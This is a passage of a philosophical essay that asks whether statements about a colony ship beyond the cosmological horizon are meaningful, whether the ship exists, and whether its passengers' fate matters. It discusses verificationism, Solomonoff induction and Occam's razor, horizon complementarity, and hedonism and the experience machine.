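If O₁ is true, the first half of D is false, so D and O₁ together entail O₃. D is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer has to allow it as an added premise. If S is true, the second half of D is false, so S and D together entail O₂. That makes S indirectly verifiable, unless D entails O₂ on its own. If it does, O₃ and not-S together entail O₂, so not-S is directly verifiable. For any statement S, then, either S or its denial meets Ayer's criterion.

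Carnap's 1928 rule has a similar flaw. "There is thunder" entails "There is thunder or this triangle is virtuous", so by his definition the sound of thunder supports the second sentence, even though he had declared "this triangle is virtuous" meaningless. He can avoid this only by first excluding such clauses from the language, but the rule was supposed to determine which ones to exclude.

Verificationists can reply that Church refuted a formula and not the idea behind it. Schlick asked the speaker to describe the difference that the nucleus would make, and did not offer a logical formula. Reading D does not help anyone describe that difference. This reply seems fair, though it leaves verificationists without a mechanical test. Church's objection changes little for the colony. Church showed that Ayer's rule counts too many statements as meaningful, so the rule cannot exclude statements about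 the ship.

W. V. Quine raised a more basic objection in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that we test sentences against experience together, not one at a time. If an instrument had shown a fault in the valve before launch, the sender could have blamed the valve, the instrument or her theory of how valves work. No observation tests "the valve is sound" alone, so we cannot list the experiences that would verify that sentence by itself. "The ship goes on beyond the horizon" does not need its own test either, since it belongs to a body of physics that we test as a whole.

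Schlick recognized part of this when he wrote that a statement about a physical thing has an unlimited number of possible verifications, each of the form "under conditions *x*, data *y* occur", and that we can find out whether the conditions hold only through more experience. A verificationist can go further and accept that only whole theories have meaning, and that they get it from their predictions. This is close to ike's view of maps, and it allows ike to claim that two complete theories with the same predictions differ only in wording, even if one of them leaves out the ship once it crosses the horizon. A realist will answer that the theory without the ship needs an extra law.

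### The past and other minds

Claims about the past raise the same problem as claims about the colony, with time in place of distance. One reader asked ike whether, if a man rolls a die, sees a six and then erases the memory, it becomes meaningless to say that the die showed a six. The answer was yes, because the roll is irrelevant to any future prediction. Similarly, ike does not think that trees "meaningfully fall in forests that nobody ever visits". This position is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that if a murderer destroyed every trace of his crime, including his own memory of it, the claim that he had a victim would become meaningless.

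The older verificationists avoided this. Schlick said that a historical event has innumerable consequences that people can check, which works unless all the traces are gone. Carnap's broad standard covers the die as well, since anyone can describe what it was like to see the six. Ayer at first treated statements about the past as rules for predicting the experiences that would confirm them, but he changed his mind. In 1946 he argued that the time at which a person lives is an accident, just as her location is. He concluded that if events far away in space are observable in principle, so are events long ago. He took the distant events as the easy case, so he would hardly have denied that statements about the colony are meaningful.

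Other minds are harder for verificationists, and they matter more here, because the sender wants people on a distant planet to be happy, not just bodies moving about. Schlick imagines two people looking at the same piece of green paper. They agree that it is yellower than the carpet and bluer than the billiard cloth, but it seems possible that one of them has the experience the other would call red. Schlick denies that this supposition means anything. He holds that to say two people have the same experience is only to say that their reactions agree. Joining their nervous systems would not test the supposition, he adds, because a person would then be comparing two experiences in a single mind.

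Carnap treats joy in the same way, holding that "A is joyful" has the same theoretical content as a statement about A's expressions, words and acts. Anything else the speaker seems to convey is an image of joy as she knows it from her own experience. He compares this with a father who names his son Black Buffalo, which calls to mind an awe-inspiring animal without stating any fact about the boy.

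On this account, the sender can still hope that the colonists live, since living colonists laugh and make plans and dead ones do not. But if she says she wants them to feel joy as well as laugh, Schlick and Carnap would say she has added nothing, and they would say the same if she wanted this for her family at home. Schlick defends this by comparison with Einstein, who showed that "at the same time" needs a new definition for events in different places. Schlick thinks "the same experience" needs a new definition for different people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could give up absolute simultaneity without losing anything they needed, but a person who gave up the idea that others feel pain would lose much of her reason for being kind to them.

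### May a moral conviction count against a theory of meaning?

That last objection relies on what we care about, and the sceptic in the daughter thread thought it was cheating to use preferences as evidence. The sceptic allowed that wanting an afterlife might raise its probability by about one in a googol (10^100).

In *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, the philosopher Alex Barber (2013) works out when a complaint like this is justified. He considers marine biologists who report that fish can suffer extreme pain. Someone who is sure that eating fish is permissible cannot conclude from this that the biologists are wrong. His conviction is no evidence against them, and it could not even break a tie between two theories. Emotivists can explain this easily, because they think that a moral conviction is neither true nor false and so cannot support a factual conclusion. Barber wants an explanation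 that also works for people who think moral claims can be true.

Barber illustrates this with a case about pizza. You want pizza and believe there is a pizzeria in the nearest town, so a trip there seems sensible. Then you vaguely remember hearing that the pizzeria has closed. It would be perverse to conclude that the memory must be wrong because the trip is sensible, since the trip is sensible only if the pizzeria is open. Barber thinks the verdict about eating fish depends in the same way on the assumption that fish do not suffer much, so using that verdict against the biologists would be circular.

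Some people resist this conclusion. Suppose an infallible oracle says that if a certain scientific theory is true, then it is permissible to torture irritating neighbours. Many people would then trust the theory less. Barber suspects they are imagining an oracle who has also confirmed that torture is wrong, which would be independent evidence against the theory.

Like the plan to get pizza, the sender's conviction that she ought to pay for the valve depends on a belief, in her case that there will be people for the valve to protect. The sceptic was therefore right that she cannot use the conviction to prove that those people will be there.

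Philosophical theories may not have the same protection from moral refutation. Barber's *Is Metaphysics Immune to Moral Refutation?* (2019) discusses modal realism, David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours, though cut off from it. If Lewis is right, whenever somebody here saves a drowning child, a counterpart elsewhere lets one drown, and the total amount of good never changes. Mark Heller concludes that modal realism is false, because we plainly ought to save the child. Torbjörn Tännsjö agrees about the implication but says it gives us no reason to doubt modal realism, and that utilitarians can accept having no obligations. Barber thinks neither has argued enough for his position.

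Barber's own answer depends on what a theory is for. Whether a sound counts as noise depends partly on whether we mind hearing it, while its level in decibels is purely a matter of physics. Barber calls philosophical theories *forensic* if, like an account of noise, they have to serve our practical and moral judgments as well as fit the science. John Locke's theory of personal identity is one, because Locke wanted it to tell us whom we may justly punish. Absurd moral results count against a forensic theory. Barber lists meaning among the concepts that may work this way.

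If he is right, verificationists are open to moral objections only when they use their theory to judge what people may care about. Schlick's advice to physicists about hidden nuclei therefore avoids such objections. ike's argument would avoid them too if, as ike says, it had no real relevance to what anyone should or should not do, but ike also calls altruism incoherent. The sender can reply that another person's suffering is bad whether or not the sender ever hears of it. She did not infer this general principle from astronomy, so Barber's charge of circularity does not apply to it.

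Some of the evidence against ike is not moral. Barber points out that we can explain the growth of resistance to slavery by saying that people came to see slavery as oppressive, without taking a stand on whether they were right. Similarly, we can note, without assuming that the parent ought to refuse, that people understand the offer of a hundred dollars to poison the daughter and argue about whether to accept it. A theory of meaning has to explain what they are arguing about. Schlick, Carnap and Ayer can do this by describing what an observer on the ship would see. ike has to answer that people can debate a meaningless topic at length, and that the parent who refuses the money does not understand her own reason.

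## The realist case that tested laws reach beyond observation

Even if the sender's hope has content, she needs some reason to think that the ship still exists. Yudkowsky answers that she already believes the laws of physics, and that they apply to the ship wherever it goes.

### From tested laws to an unseen ship

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* makes the argument about a photon, a particle of light, that somebody sends into a void between superclusters and that eventually crosses the horizon.

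1. A great many observations support certain general laws, which keep predicting new observations correctly.
2. These laws contain no exception for things beyond somebody's horizon.
3. So they imply that the photon goes on existing after it crosses.
4. Anyone who believes the laws should believe what they imply.
5. A law that deletes the photon at the horizon would be an extra assumption, and no observation supports it.

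Step 4 concerns probability. A person who is 99 per cent sure of the laws should be at least 99 per cent sure that the photon still exists, because it does if the laws hold. Yudkowsky calls the photon an *implied invisible*, an undetectable thing whose existence follows from tested general laws. An *additional invisible* is an undetectable thing that somebody posits without support from any tested law. His examples are the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, eating the photon, and a speck of dust that somebody believes, for no reason, stopped it. He first advises against believing in additional invisibles, then corrects this to say that, strictly, a person should keep the probability they assigned before looking at any evidence.

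The point about the dust speck also applies to the valve. The laws imply that the ship does not vanish, but not that the valve holds. If tests before the launch showed that one valve in fifty fails in its second month, the sender should expect the same 2 per cent chance of failure beyond the range of observation as she would at home. If she became convinced that this valve had failed, she would be believing in an additional invisible. The argument therefore lets her assign a sensible probability to what she hopes for, but doesn't settle whether it happens.

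Yudkowsky adds that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. The law needs more careful wording than he gives it, because light loses energy as space stretches, and cosmologists do not usually treat the total energy of an expanding universe as fixed. But general relativity has a local version, on which energy and momentum never disappear from a small region, and this is enough to rule out a vanishing ship. One reader objected, much like the sceptic in the daughter thread, that all the evidence for conservation comes from things within people's reach. Nobody has tested the law past the horizon, but nobody has tested it in most places within reach either, and the law as physicists write it does not mention distance from an observer. The objector has to add a clause limiting the law to things within reach, so it matters how much that clause should count against the theory.

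### What an extra law costs

Yudkowsky thinks Occam's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, should count laws instead of objects. The razor can seem to favour deletion, since a universe that stops at the horizon contains fewer things. He recalls reading, though he could not find the source, that people once used it this way against the idea that the Milky Way consists of stars. He appeals to two formal versions of the razor to support counting laws.

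*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations. A program n bits long gets a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of about 2⁻ⁿ, regardless of how much memory or time it uses. In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky compares Maxwell's equations for electricity with the theory that an angry god, Thor, makes lightning. Thor is easier to explain to people because they already understand anger. But a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far shorter than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind.

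In the *minimum message length* approach, one imagines writing to somebody who has to reconstruct the data. The message states the hypothesis and then encodes the data with its help, and the best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of hypothesis + length of data given the hypothesis.

However many stars obey an equation, the writer needs to write it down only once.

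Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to state the ordinary laws and the universe's initial conditions, and another 5,000 bits to state the sender's lifelong record of observations to a reader who already has those laws and conditions. These figures are invented, but the comparisons do not depend on them.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for her observations | Prior, relative to the first row |
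|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| The same laws and start, which also produce a billion more galaxies | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Ordinary laws plus a 100-bit rule that deletes whatever crosses the horizon | 1,100 | 5,000 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| A billion more galaxies, with a separate 100-bit position for each | 100,000,001,000 | 5,000 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, different strings of 100 bits, and the probability has to be shared among all the rules that such strings could express. To make up for the penalty, the deletion rule would need 100 bits of evidence, where one bit is an observation twice as likely under the rule as without it. It can never get any from the sender, because her observations are equally likely either way:

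posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 1.

Nothing she sees after the crossing can change these odds. Her confidence that the ship did not vanish depends entirely on the prior, so the prior matters more here than in ordinary science, where new data can correct a bad one.

A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, and the deletion rule would probably need more. Every observer has a different horizon, so a rule that deletes whatever leaves the sender's reach has to specify her among everything else in the universe. The exact number of bits depends on the programming language, though, and a language could be designed in which "delete at the horizon" is a one-bit command. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a post on LessWrong, lists whether complexity is objective as an open question. The factor of 2¹⁰⁰ is therefore only an illustration,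 but the rule still takes extra bits in any language not designed to favour it.

### Starting conditions and addresses

A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* objected that a friend who received the program without the quarks' positions could not simulate anything, so the positions are as much a part of the code as the laws. Another reader answered that data count toward the program's complexity, after compression, but the memory it uses does not. Yudkowsky had likewise conceded that extra quarks make a model less probable if it predicts well only because it specifies exactly where every quark is.

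This objection does not apply to the ship. Any theory that accounts for what the sender saw at the launch already has to describe the ship, and the laws extend that description to later times without further data. But a theory can include matter that was always beyond her horizon without further data only if that matter developed from the same simple beginning as the matter she can see.

An observer in a large universe also has to specify where she is, which takes additional bits. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the whole universe predicts nothing for us until we add our own location. It takes about 30 bits to number a billion galaxies and about 31 to number two billion, so doubling the number of galaxies adds only about one bit. The colony need not make the sender's address any longer, since she can give it as a place and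 a date. If she had to pick herself out from a list of everyone who ever lives, a colony that doubled the length of the list would add one bit.

Including addresses in a theory's length also prevents a misuse of Occam's razor. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a very short program can run every possible program, a little at a time. It will produce everything that the sender experiences, along with every other possible universe, and it seems simpler than physics if memory use isn't counted. Hutter takes the idea further by writing the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete digital snapshot of our universe. But nobody can use the snapshot without knowing where it is in the string, and stating its location amounts to stating the snapshot itself. Once Hutter includes the address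 in the theory's length, the theory that everything exists has no advantage over ordinary physics.

### A method for predicting observations

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's use of it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the basic task as predicting the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, given the symbols so far. The answer is a probability for the next symbol. If the sequence encodes everything the sender observes, no symbol after the crossing depends on the ship. She could calculate the odds of all her future experiences without asking what the programs describe. In *This Territory Does Not Exist*, ike goes no further than these predictions.

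To go further, Yudkowsky must also assume that the shortest program describes the world, even in the parts of its memory that never affect the output. He usually takes this for granted. The assumption has some support, because the sender relies on it whenever she infers from her observations that a closed room still has furniture in it. She needs a reason to give it up only for the ship, and if she gives it up everywhere, she has adopted ike's view, which treats her neighbours no differently from the colonists.

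Sterkenburg also doubts that the method justifies a preference for simplicity. He describes a predictor that takes a weighted average of many theories' forecasts. If the data come from one of these theories, the predictor's forecasts almost certainly converge on the right probabilities. This is true for any positive weights, even if the simple theories don't get the largest ones. The weights affect only how much worse than the true theory the predictor can do along the way. On one standard way of scoring errors, a predictor that gives a theory a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ never does more than 100 bits worse than that theory. A sender who gave most of her weight to the deletion rule would predict no worse as a result, because that rule and the ordinary laws make the same forecasts for her.

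No one can run a perfect version of the method either. Sterkenburg adapts a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than one half. A computer can produce this sequence, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern.

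Sterkenburg had already concluded in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the approach does not justify Occam's razor, and that what it presents as simplicity is an assumption about what computers can calculate. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) nonetheless claims in its title to prove the razor, though it acknowledges that earlier attempts to derive it from Bayes' theorem alone fell short. If Sterkenburg is right, the sender has to assume that the world tends to follow simple laws. She makes the same assumption when she expects the valve to work tomorrow as it did today, so a critic who rejects it for the ship will have trouble keeping it for the valve on the test bench.

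### How words reach past the horizon

The argument assumes that the sender can think about the ship after she has lost all contact with it. Yudkowsky's October 2012 essay *Causal Reference* explains how she can. It begins with somebody who goes outdoors at various times and finds it either bright and warm or dark and cool. She supposes these sensations have a hidden cause and calls it the Sun. Her word refers to the actual Sun, and not to "an anteater in Venezuela", because tracing her sensations back to their cause leads to the Sun.

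Once the ship is past the horizon, it can no longer cause any sensation in the sender. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky still connects it to the sender's observations by tracing causes backwards and then forwards. She saw the shipyard, and the shipyard caused the ship. She has also seen many objects persist, which is how she knows the law that connects the ship before the crossing with the ship after it.

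He contrasts this with a case where the route fails. Suppose our world is a computer program, and its programmer has added two variables that change whenever Yudkowsky sneezes but never affect anything in our world. One day Yudkowsky happens to wonder whether some variable registers his sneezes by switching to 1. He seems to have had a true thought, but nothing settles which of the two variables it is about, or which of its values he means by "1". Nobody inside the program could ever have observed a link like the one between his sneezes and these variables.

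A reader found it odd that Occam's razor should support belief in the last events in the universe, which will have causes but no effects. Someone replied under *Causal Reference* that these events follow from physics we have already tested, so we can talk about them for the same reason we can talk about the ship.

The account treats cause and effect as part of the world, and several readers of *The Fabric of Real Things* thought this was a mistake. They regarded causation as a tool for people with limited knowledge, which an all-knowing being would not need. Another reader suggested avoiding the problem by using the basic equations of physics, in which what happens at a place depends only on its immediate surroundings a moment earlier. This gives a chain from the shipyard to the ship without any further notion of a cause. This reader admitted that the equations work equally well backwards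 in time. That seems harmless here, because Yudkowsky needs to trace the chain in both directions anyway.

A claim can be meaningful even when we should think it false, as with the claim that there is a chocolate cake in the centre of the Sun. In *No Logical Positivist I*, Yudkowsky holds that this claim has content because it combines concepts we already have from experience, such as suns and cakes, within the general framework of space and time. A reader in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion of that essay, explained why we should also think it false. Experience supports the view that cakes rarely appear out of nothing, so one is very unlikely to have appeared in the Sun on a given day. The cake is an additional invisible, and the same tested physics that counts against it supports belief in the ship.

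Ayer would probably have found the sentence about the cake as meaningful as the one about the lunar mountain, and another reader in that discussion thought so too. Unlike the positivists, Yudkowsky holds that a person can have good reason to prefer one of two theories even when no observation will ever favour either.

### Understanding a claim without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen agrees that claims about undetectable things can be literally true or false, but he sees no need to believe them. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he called his position *constructive empiricism*. On this view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that whatever they imply about observable things is true. A scientist who accepts a theory only has to believe that it is empirically adequate, and can remain agnostic about electrons.

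A constructive empiricist who accepts current physics should believe that the ship goes on, even though his view may seem to let the sender understand her hope without that belief. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if people would see it when it was in front of them under the right conditions. The moons of Jupiter are observable because astronauts could look at them from nearby, and the colonists and the valve are observable by the same test. Empirical adequacy covers observable things even if nobody ever observes them. A constructive empiricist could stay agnostic about Yudkowsky's photon, so the ship is a better example for persuading him.

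A stricter agnostic might believe only in what she herself can still reach. She would then have to stop believing in the ship when it crossed, even though she had learned nothing new about it. The one-observer version of verificationism has the same odd result.

### A simulation that deletes what nobody at home can see

Suppose instead that our world is a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it saves memory by deleting everything that passes the sender's horizon. Her evidence for the laws of physics would be the same. The penalty of 2¹⁰⁰ does not rule this out. Whoever runs the simulation would have to pay for memory, which Solomonoff's method ignores, and so would have a reason for the deletion that would not exist if it were simply a law of nature.

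If *s* is the probability that we live in a simulation and *d* is the probability that such a simulation would delete the ship, and if nothing else threatens its existence, the probability that it persists is

1 − *sd*.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is a simulation, and an even chance that the ship would be deleted in a simulation, the probability that the ship still exists is 95 per cent. A person can be confident that ships do not vanish in an unsimulated world and still be unsure what happens in a simulated one.

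The value of *d* depends on whose experiences the programmer wants to keep running. If the simulation exists for the sender alone, deleting the ship saves memory without changing anything she experiences. If it exists for everybody in it, the colonists are always within their own horizon, and the programmer has no more reason to delete them than to delete her. Nobody knows how to estimate any of this, so the hypothesis can lower the sender's confidence, but she can't say by how much.

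### Horizons in quantum gravity

A more serious objection comes from physics, because Yudkowsky's third step depends on what the true laws are. In general relativity, nothing special happens at the horizon, and the crew would not notice crossing it. Some physicists who want to combine general relativity with quantum theory doubt that a single description can cover both sides of the horizon.

The idea began with black holes. An outside observer never sees a falling traveller cross the edge, just as the sender never sees the ship cross her horizon. The hole eventually evaporates, and if quantum theory holds throughout, its radiation carries away scrambled information about everything that fell in. But the traveller should pass through the edge unharmed, so the same information would exist both inside the hole and in the radiation, which is impossible under quantum theory. In 1993 Leonard Susskind,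 Lárus Thorlacius and John Uglum proposed *black hole complementarity*, the view that the outside observer's account and the traveller's are both correct, and that they don't contradict each other because no single observer can see both copies.

Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Susskind applied this idea to the expanding universe in "Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant" (2002). Under *horizon complementarity*, a complete theory for one observer describes only the region within her horizon, and she does not have to add a separate world beyond it. A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* wrote that, as seen from Earth, the ship never crosses the horizon, and a "scrambled ghost image" of it probably comes back one day as radiation from the horizon. The reader gave no source, and the comparison with black holes is uncertain because a cosmological horizon does not evaporate away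 as a black hole does.

Observers are also central to more recent work. In 2022 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, Roberto Longo, Geoff Penington and Edward Witten constructed a theory of the region available to one observer in a simple accelerating universe, and they had to include the observer and her clock to make it work. Some calculations suggest that a universe whose space is closed, like the surface of a sphere, has only one possible quantum state, so it seems that nothing could happen in it. Daniel Harlow, Mykhaylo Usatyuk and Ying Zhao (2025) proposed that each observer in such a universe nevertheless has an approximate quantum theory of her own, which is more accurate the more complex she is. Their result does not directly concern a ship beyond a cosmological horizon, but it weakens the appeal to one description for everybody.

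If such theories mean that only the sender's region exists, then the laws do not imply any colonists, and the colonists become an additional invisible entity. But nothing in the equations marks out her region as the real one. In the colonists' description, they carry on as usual and the people at home fade into a horizon. To claim that only her own description is true, the sender would need an assumption much like the deletion rule, and it would be just as hard to explain why that assumption should favour her.

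The more natural conclusion is that each description is correct for the observer it belongs to. The colonists are then alive in their own description, which is where the sender wants them to be alive. She may have to give up the idea of one world that contains both her family and the colonists, and with it any straightforward way of adding up everybody's happiness. This is still speculative, because no experiment has tested horizon complementarity. Dyson and her colleagues thought that their assumptions led to deep paradoxes, and in 2012 Ahmed Almheiri and three colleagues argued that even the original assumptions about black holes contradict one another.

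### What an unsure sender should do

Suppose these doubts leave the sender only 90 per cent confident that there will be a ship beyond the horizon. The better valve protects nobody if the ship vanishes, so it is worth less to her than if she were certain. If she would pay up to 1,000 dollars for it when certain, and she values chances in proportion to their probability, she should now pay up to 900. At 50 per cent confidence, she should pay up to 500. Doubt would stop her from buying the valve only if it lowered this limit below the price.

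One reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* proposed a rule that simplifies some of these choices. A person can ignore a possible model of the world, however probable, if it gives her no reason to prefer any action. Suppose two valves cost the same and one is sturdier. If the ship vanishes, it doesn't matter which valve the sender chose, so she can ignore that possibility and take the sturdier one. She can't ignore it if the sturdier valve costs more, because she would do better to keep the money if the ship vanishes.

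An agnostic may refuse to give any probability at all, but she still has to decide whether to buy the valve. If she never buys it, she treats the passengers as she would if she were sure they were gone, and her agnosticism gives her no reason to do that.

### The demons who punish a word

Yudkowsky admits that additional invisibles cause trouble in some "exotic cases". In his example, undetectable demons are watching you, and if you ever say "Niblick", they will torture 3^^^3 victims for a year, somewhere you can never check. That number is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high.

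He advised leaving the probability of such things unchanged, but here even a tiny probability is too much. If the story takes 1,000 bits to state, its prior is about one in 10³⁰¹, and multiplying 3^^^3 by this fraction hardly reduces it. A person who minimizes the expected number of victims should therefore never say the word, and should give up almost anything else to avoid saying it. One reader reported saying it anyway, because of the warning.

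Insisting that the story must be less probable than one in 3^^^3 does not help. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* contains an argument against probabilities that small. For any probability distribution, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than one chance in 3^^^3. That description of the number is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given the number a much better chance. The story about the demons is also short, so the same argument applies to it.

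This story and its opposite cancel out only if they are exactly equally probable. In the opposite story, the demons torture just as many people *unless* you say "Niblick". If that story takes one more bit to state, it is half as likely, and the difference in the expected number of victims is still astronomically large.

Yudkowsky replies only that he cannot think of a case in which his principle fails in practice. His later account of reference does not seem to give him a stronger reply. In *Causal Reference* he imagines civilizations that live on the hairs of his nose and are wrecked when he sneezes, but can never affect him. He doubts that we could talk about such things. The demons are equally cut off from us, so he could argue that the threat has no definite content and nobody needs to weigh it. However, he accepts the cake in the Sun as meaningful because we already understand suns and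 cakes. We also already understand torture and victims, so it is hard to see how he could dismiss the demons as meaningless and keep the cake.

Someone who wants to ignore the demons but still buy the valve could cap how much enormous numbers of victims can count, or refuse to act on probabilities that come only from the length of a description. Either policy would still let her buy the valve, since the ship carries an ordinary number of people and the chance that the valve will fail comes from tests on other valves.

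## The view that only experience or possible contact matters

A critic can accept everything physics implies about the ship and still ask why the sender should care what happens to it. People who see no reason for her to care usually rely on one of three claims, which sound alike because each ties value to observation.

- On the *own-experience view*, only what I experience matters to me.
- On the *any-experience view*, only what somebody experiences matters, whoever and wherever they are.
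- On the *contact view*, only what I could still interact with matters to me.

The three views disagree about whom the sender has reason to care about. The friend in the last column never finds out that his family despises him, and his life feels exactly as it would if they loved him.

| | A happy colonist beyond the horizon | A stranger in pain in the next town | A friend whose family secretly despises him |
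|---|---|---|---|
| Own-experience view | No | Only if it affects what she experiences | Only if it affects what she experiences |
| Any-experience view | Yes | Yes | No, as far as the secret goes |
| Contact view | No | Yes | Yes |

Hedonistic utilitarians hold the any-experience view. Sumner (1996) describes the theory of welfare behind it, which Jeremy Bentham, James and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick shared. Roughly, a person's life goes well for him if he finds it agreeable and badly if he finds it distressing. The utilitarian then adds up everybody's welfare:

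V = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt,

where hᵢ(t) is how pleasant person i's experience is at time t, with a minus sign if it is unpleasant. Nothing in the formula depends on where the sender is or what she knows. If 500 colonists would each have lived another 40 happy years, a failed valve costs the world 20,000 happy years, although the sender's own share of the sum stays the same. A hedonistic utilitarian therefore has as much reason as anyone to buy the better valve.

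The sender may want the colonists to build a real town, but a hedonistic utilitarian would think it just as good if they slept on the ship and had an equally pleasant dream of one. This view also gives no value to things that nobody experiences, such as the beautiful but unobserved world that the philosopher G. E. Moore described.

### The experience requirement

The own-experience view gets most of its support from a thesis about well-being. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Ben Bramble bases hedonism on the *experience requirement*, the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how her experiences feel. On a stricter version, a person whose lifetime experiences feel exactly the same in two worlds is equally well off in both. The sender's experiences are the same whether the colonists live or die, so by this test their fate makes her neither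 better nor worse off.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers one argument for the requirement. To benefit a person is to change her, he reasons, and a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing benefits her unless it changes her body or mind. If we add that bodily changes she never feels don't matter in themselves, then only changes in her experiences can benefit her. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, illustrates the idea with a man who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Two worlds could differ by a single atom, far away from him, so that he gets his wish in only one. It is hard to believe that the extra atom makes him better or worse off.

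Kagan admitted that he had no argument for his first premise, though he found it "overwhelmingly plausible". Lukas replies that well-being measures how good a person's *life* is for him, and that a life includes more than a body and a mind. An exact copy of you in an otherwise empty universe would have the same body and mind but no children, house or country. A biographer would have to describe the two lives differently, and Lukas thinks a full biography would also include whether what you wanted came about. This reply shows that two lives can differ even if the person is the same in both. But a biography also includes facts that do nobody any good, such as the weather on the day its subject was born, so Lukas still needs a reason to think an unnoticed success is good for the person.

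A newer argument starts from the fact that a rock can't be well or badly off. The experience requirement explains this because rocks have no experiences. But other theories can explain it too. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a rock can't be well or badly off because it wants nothing.

Even if the requirement is true, it does not follow that the sender should be indifferent to the colonists. That conclusion takes three premises.

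1. Nothing makes the sender's life better or worse unless it affects her experience.
2. The colonists' fate does not affect her experience.
3. She has reason to care only about what makes her own life better or worse.
4. So she has no reason to care about the colonists' fate.

The third premise is egoism, which does not depend on horizons or observation. It implies that she also has no reason to feed a hungry neighbour, except for what she gets out of it. Bentham and Sidgwick would have accepted the first premise, but as utilitarians they would have rejected the conclusion, because the experience requirement applies to the colonists too, and whether a valve fails greatly affects what they experience.

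### A machine, a deceived man and a sealed box

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against the idea that only experience makes a life good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the programme in advance, and once inside you forget that you are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He suggested that we want to do certain things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

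The pill that would make the sender feel certain of the ship's safety works like a small experience machine, and so would a lifetime of forged letters from cheerful colonists. If she would forget making the choice, the own-experience view implies that she should prefer either one to the better valve. Most people in her place would surely want the valve. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Normative reductionism* (2019), a short post on how the value of a world depends on its parts, gjm described a similar choice. He would hate being tricked into thinking that his family had been murdered, but he would choose this over their actual murder.

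Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) describes a man who is betrayed by his friends and despised by people who are polite to his face, but who never finds out. Lukas develops the example into a businessman whose wife hates him, whose children despise him and whose colleagues ridicule him behind his back. They are all superb actors, and he dies happy. Hedonists have to say that his life was excellent for him, while many other people think it would have been better if the love had been real. Nagel also argues that discovering a betrayal hurts because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it seems backwards to say betrayal is bad only because discovering it would hurt.

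In the sealed box case, from the comments under *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the victim suffers fifty years of agony. The machine and the businessman, by contrast, suggest that a life can go badly even though it feels good from the inside. Hedonists therefore count the box as terrible, and they can use it against the other two views. If only the builder's experience matters, the torture stops mattering to him once he forgets about it. On the contact view, it stops mattering once nothing from inside can ever get out.

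The commenter defended this judgment by calling it one of the stronger drives "inbuilt" in him, which describes his psychology but doesn't justify the judgment. A sceptic could answer that the drive evolved among people who could hear each other scream, and that it misfires when the box is sealed. But the same evolutionary argument would also undermine concern for people whose screams we can hear. Natural selection presumably gave us that concern because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet few people conclude that a nearby victim's pain matters only for that reason.

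### Replies from hedonists

Bramble says hedonism has few defenders today mainly because of three objections. One is the experience machine. Another, the "philosophy of swine" objection, is that hedonism values pleasures fit only for pigs. The third appeals to the "resonance constraint", the idea that what is good for a person must appeal to her in some way. Recent defenders of hedonism include Roger Crisp, Fred Feldman, Chris Heathwood and Ben Bradley.

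Hedonists can reply that people may refuse the machine because they fear it will break down, because they like the life they already have or because they feel they owe something to others. Psychologists who have offered people this choice find that the answers depend on how they put the question. Hedonists can also explain why we dislike deception even when it does no harm. In ordinary life the truth tends to come out, so people who care about having real friends usually end up happier than those who settle for flattery. We may carry this attitude over to imaginary cases in which the truth never comes out.

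Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, avoids many of these replies by asking nobody to choose. He compares two people with identical experiences, one living in the real world and the other in the machine. The machine never breaks down, and neither person has to give anything up. If the first life is better for the person living it, something besides experience must affect well-being. Lin thinks the intuition that it is better gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not refute it. A hedonist can still suspect that we pity the person in the machine because *we* know about the machine.

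Some philosophers keep the experience requirement but reject hedonism. *Is pleasure all that is good about experience? (2019)* argues that experiences can be valuable for more than their pleasantness. This helps answer the objection that hedonism is a philosophy of swine, since understanding a proof may be a better experience than wallowing in mud. Nozick's objection still applies, because his machine can supply the experience of understanding a proof as easily as any other.

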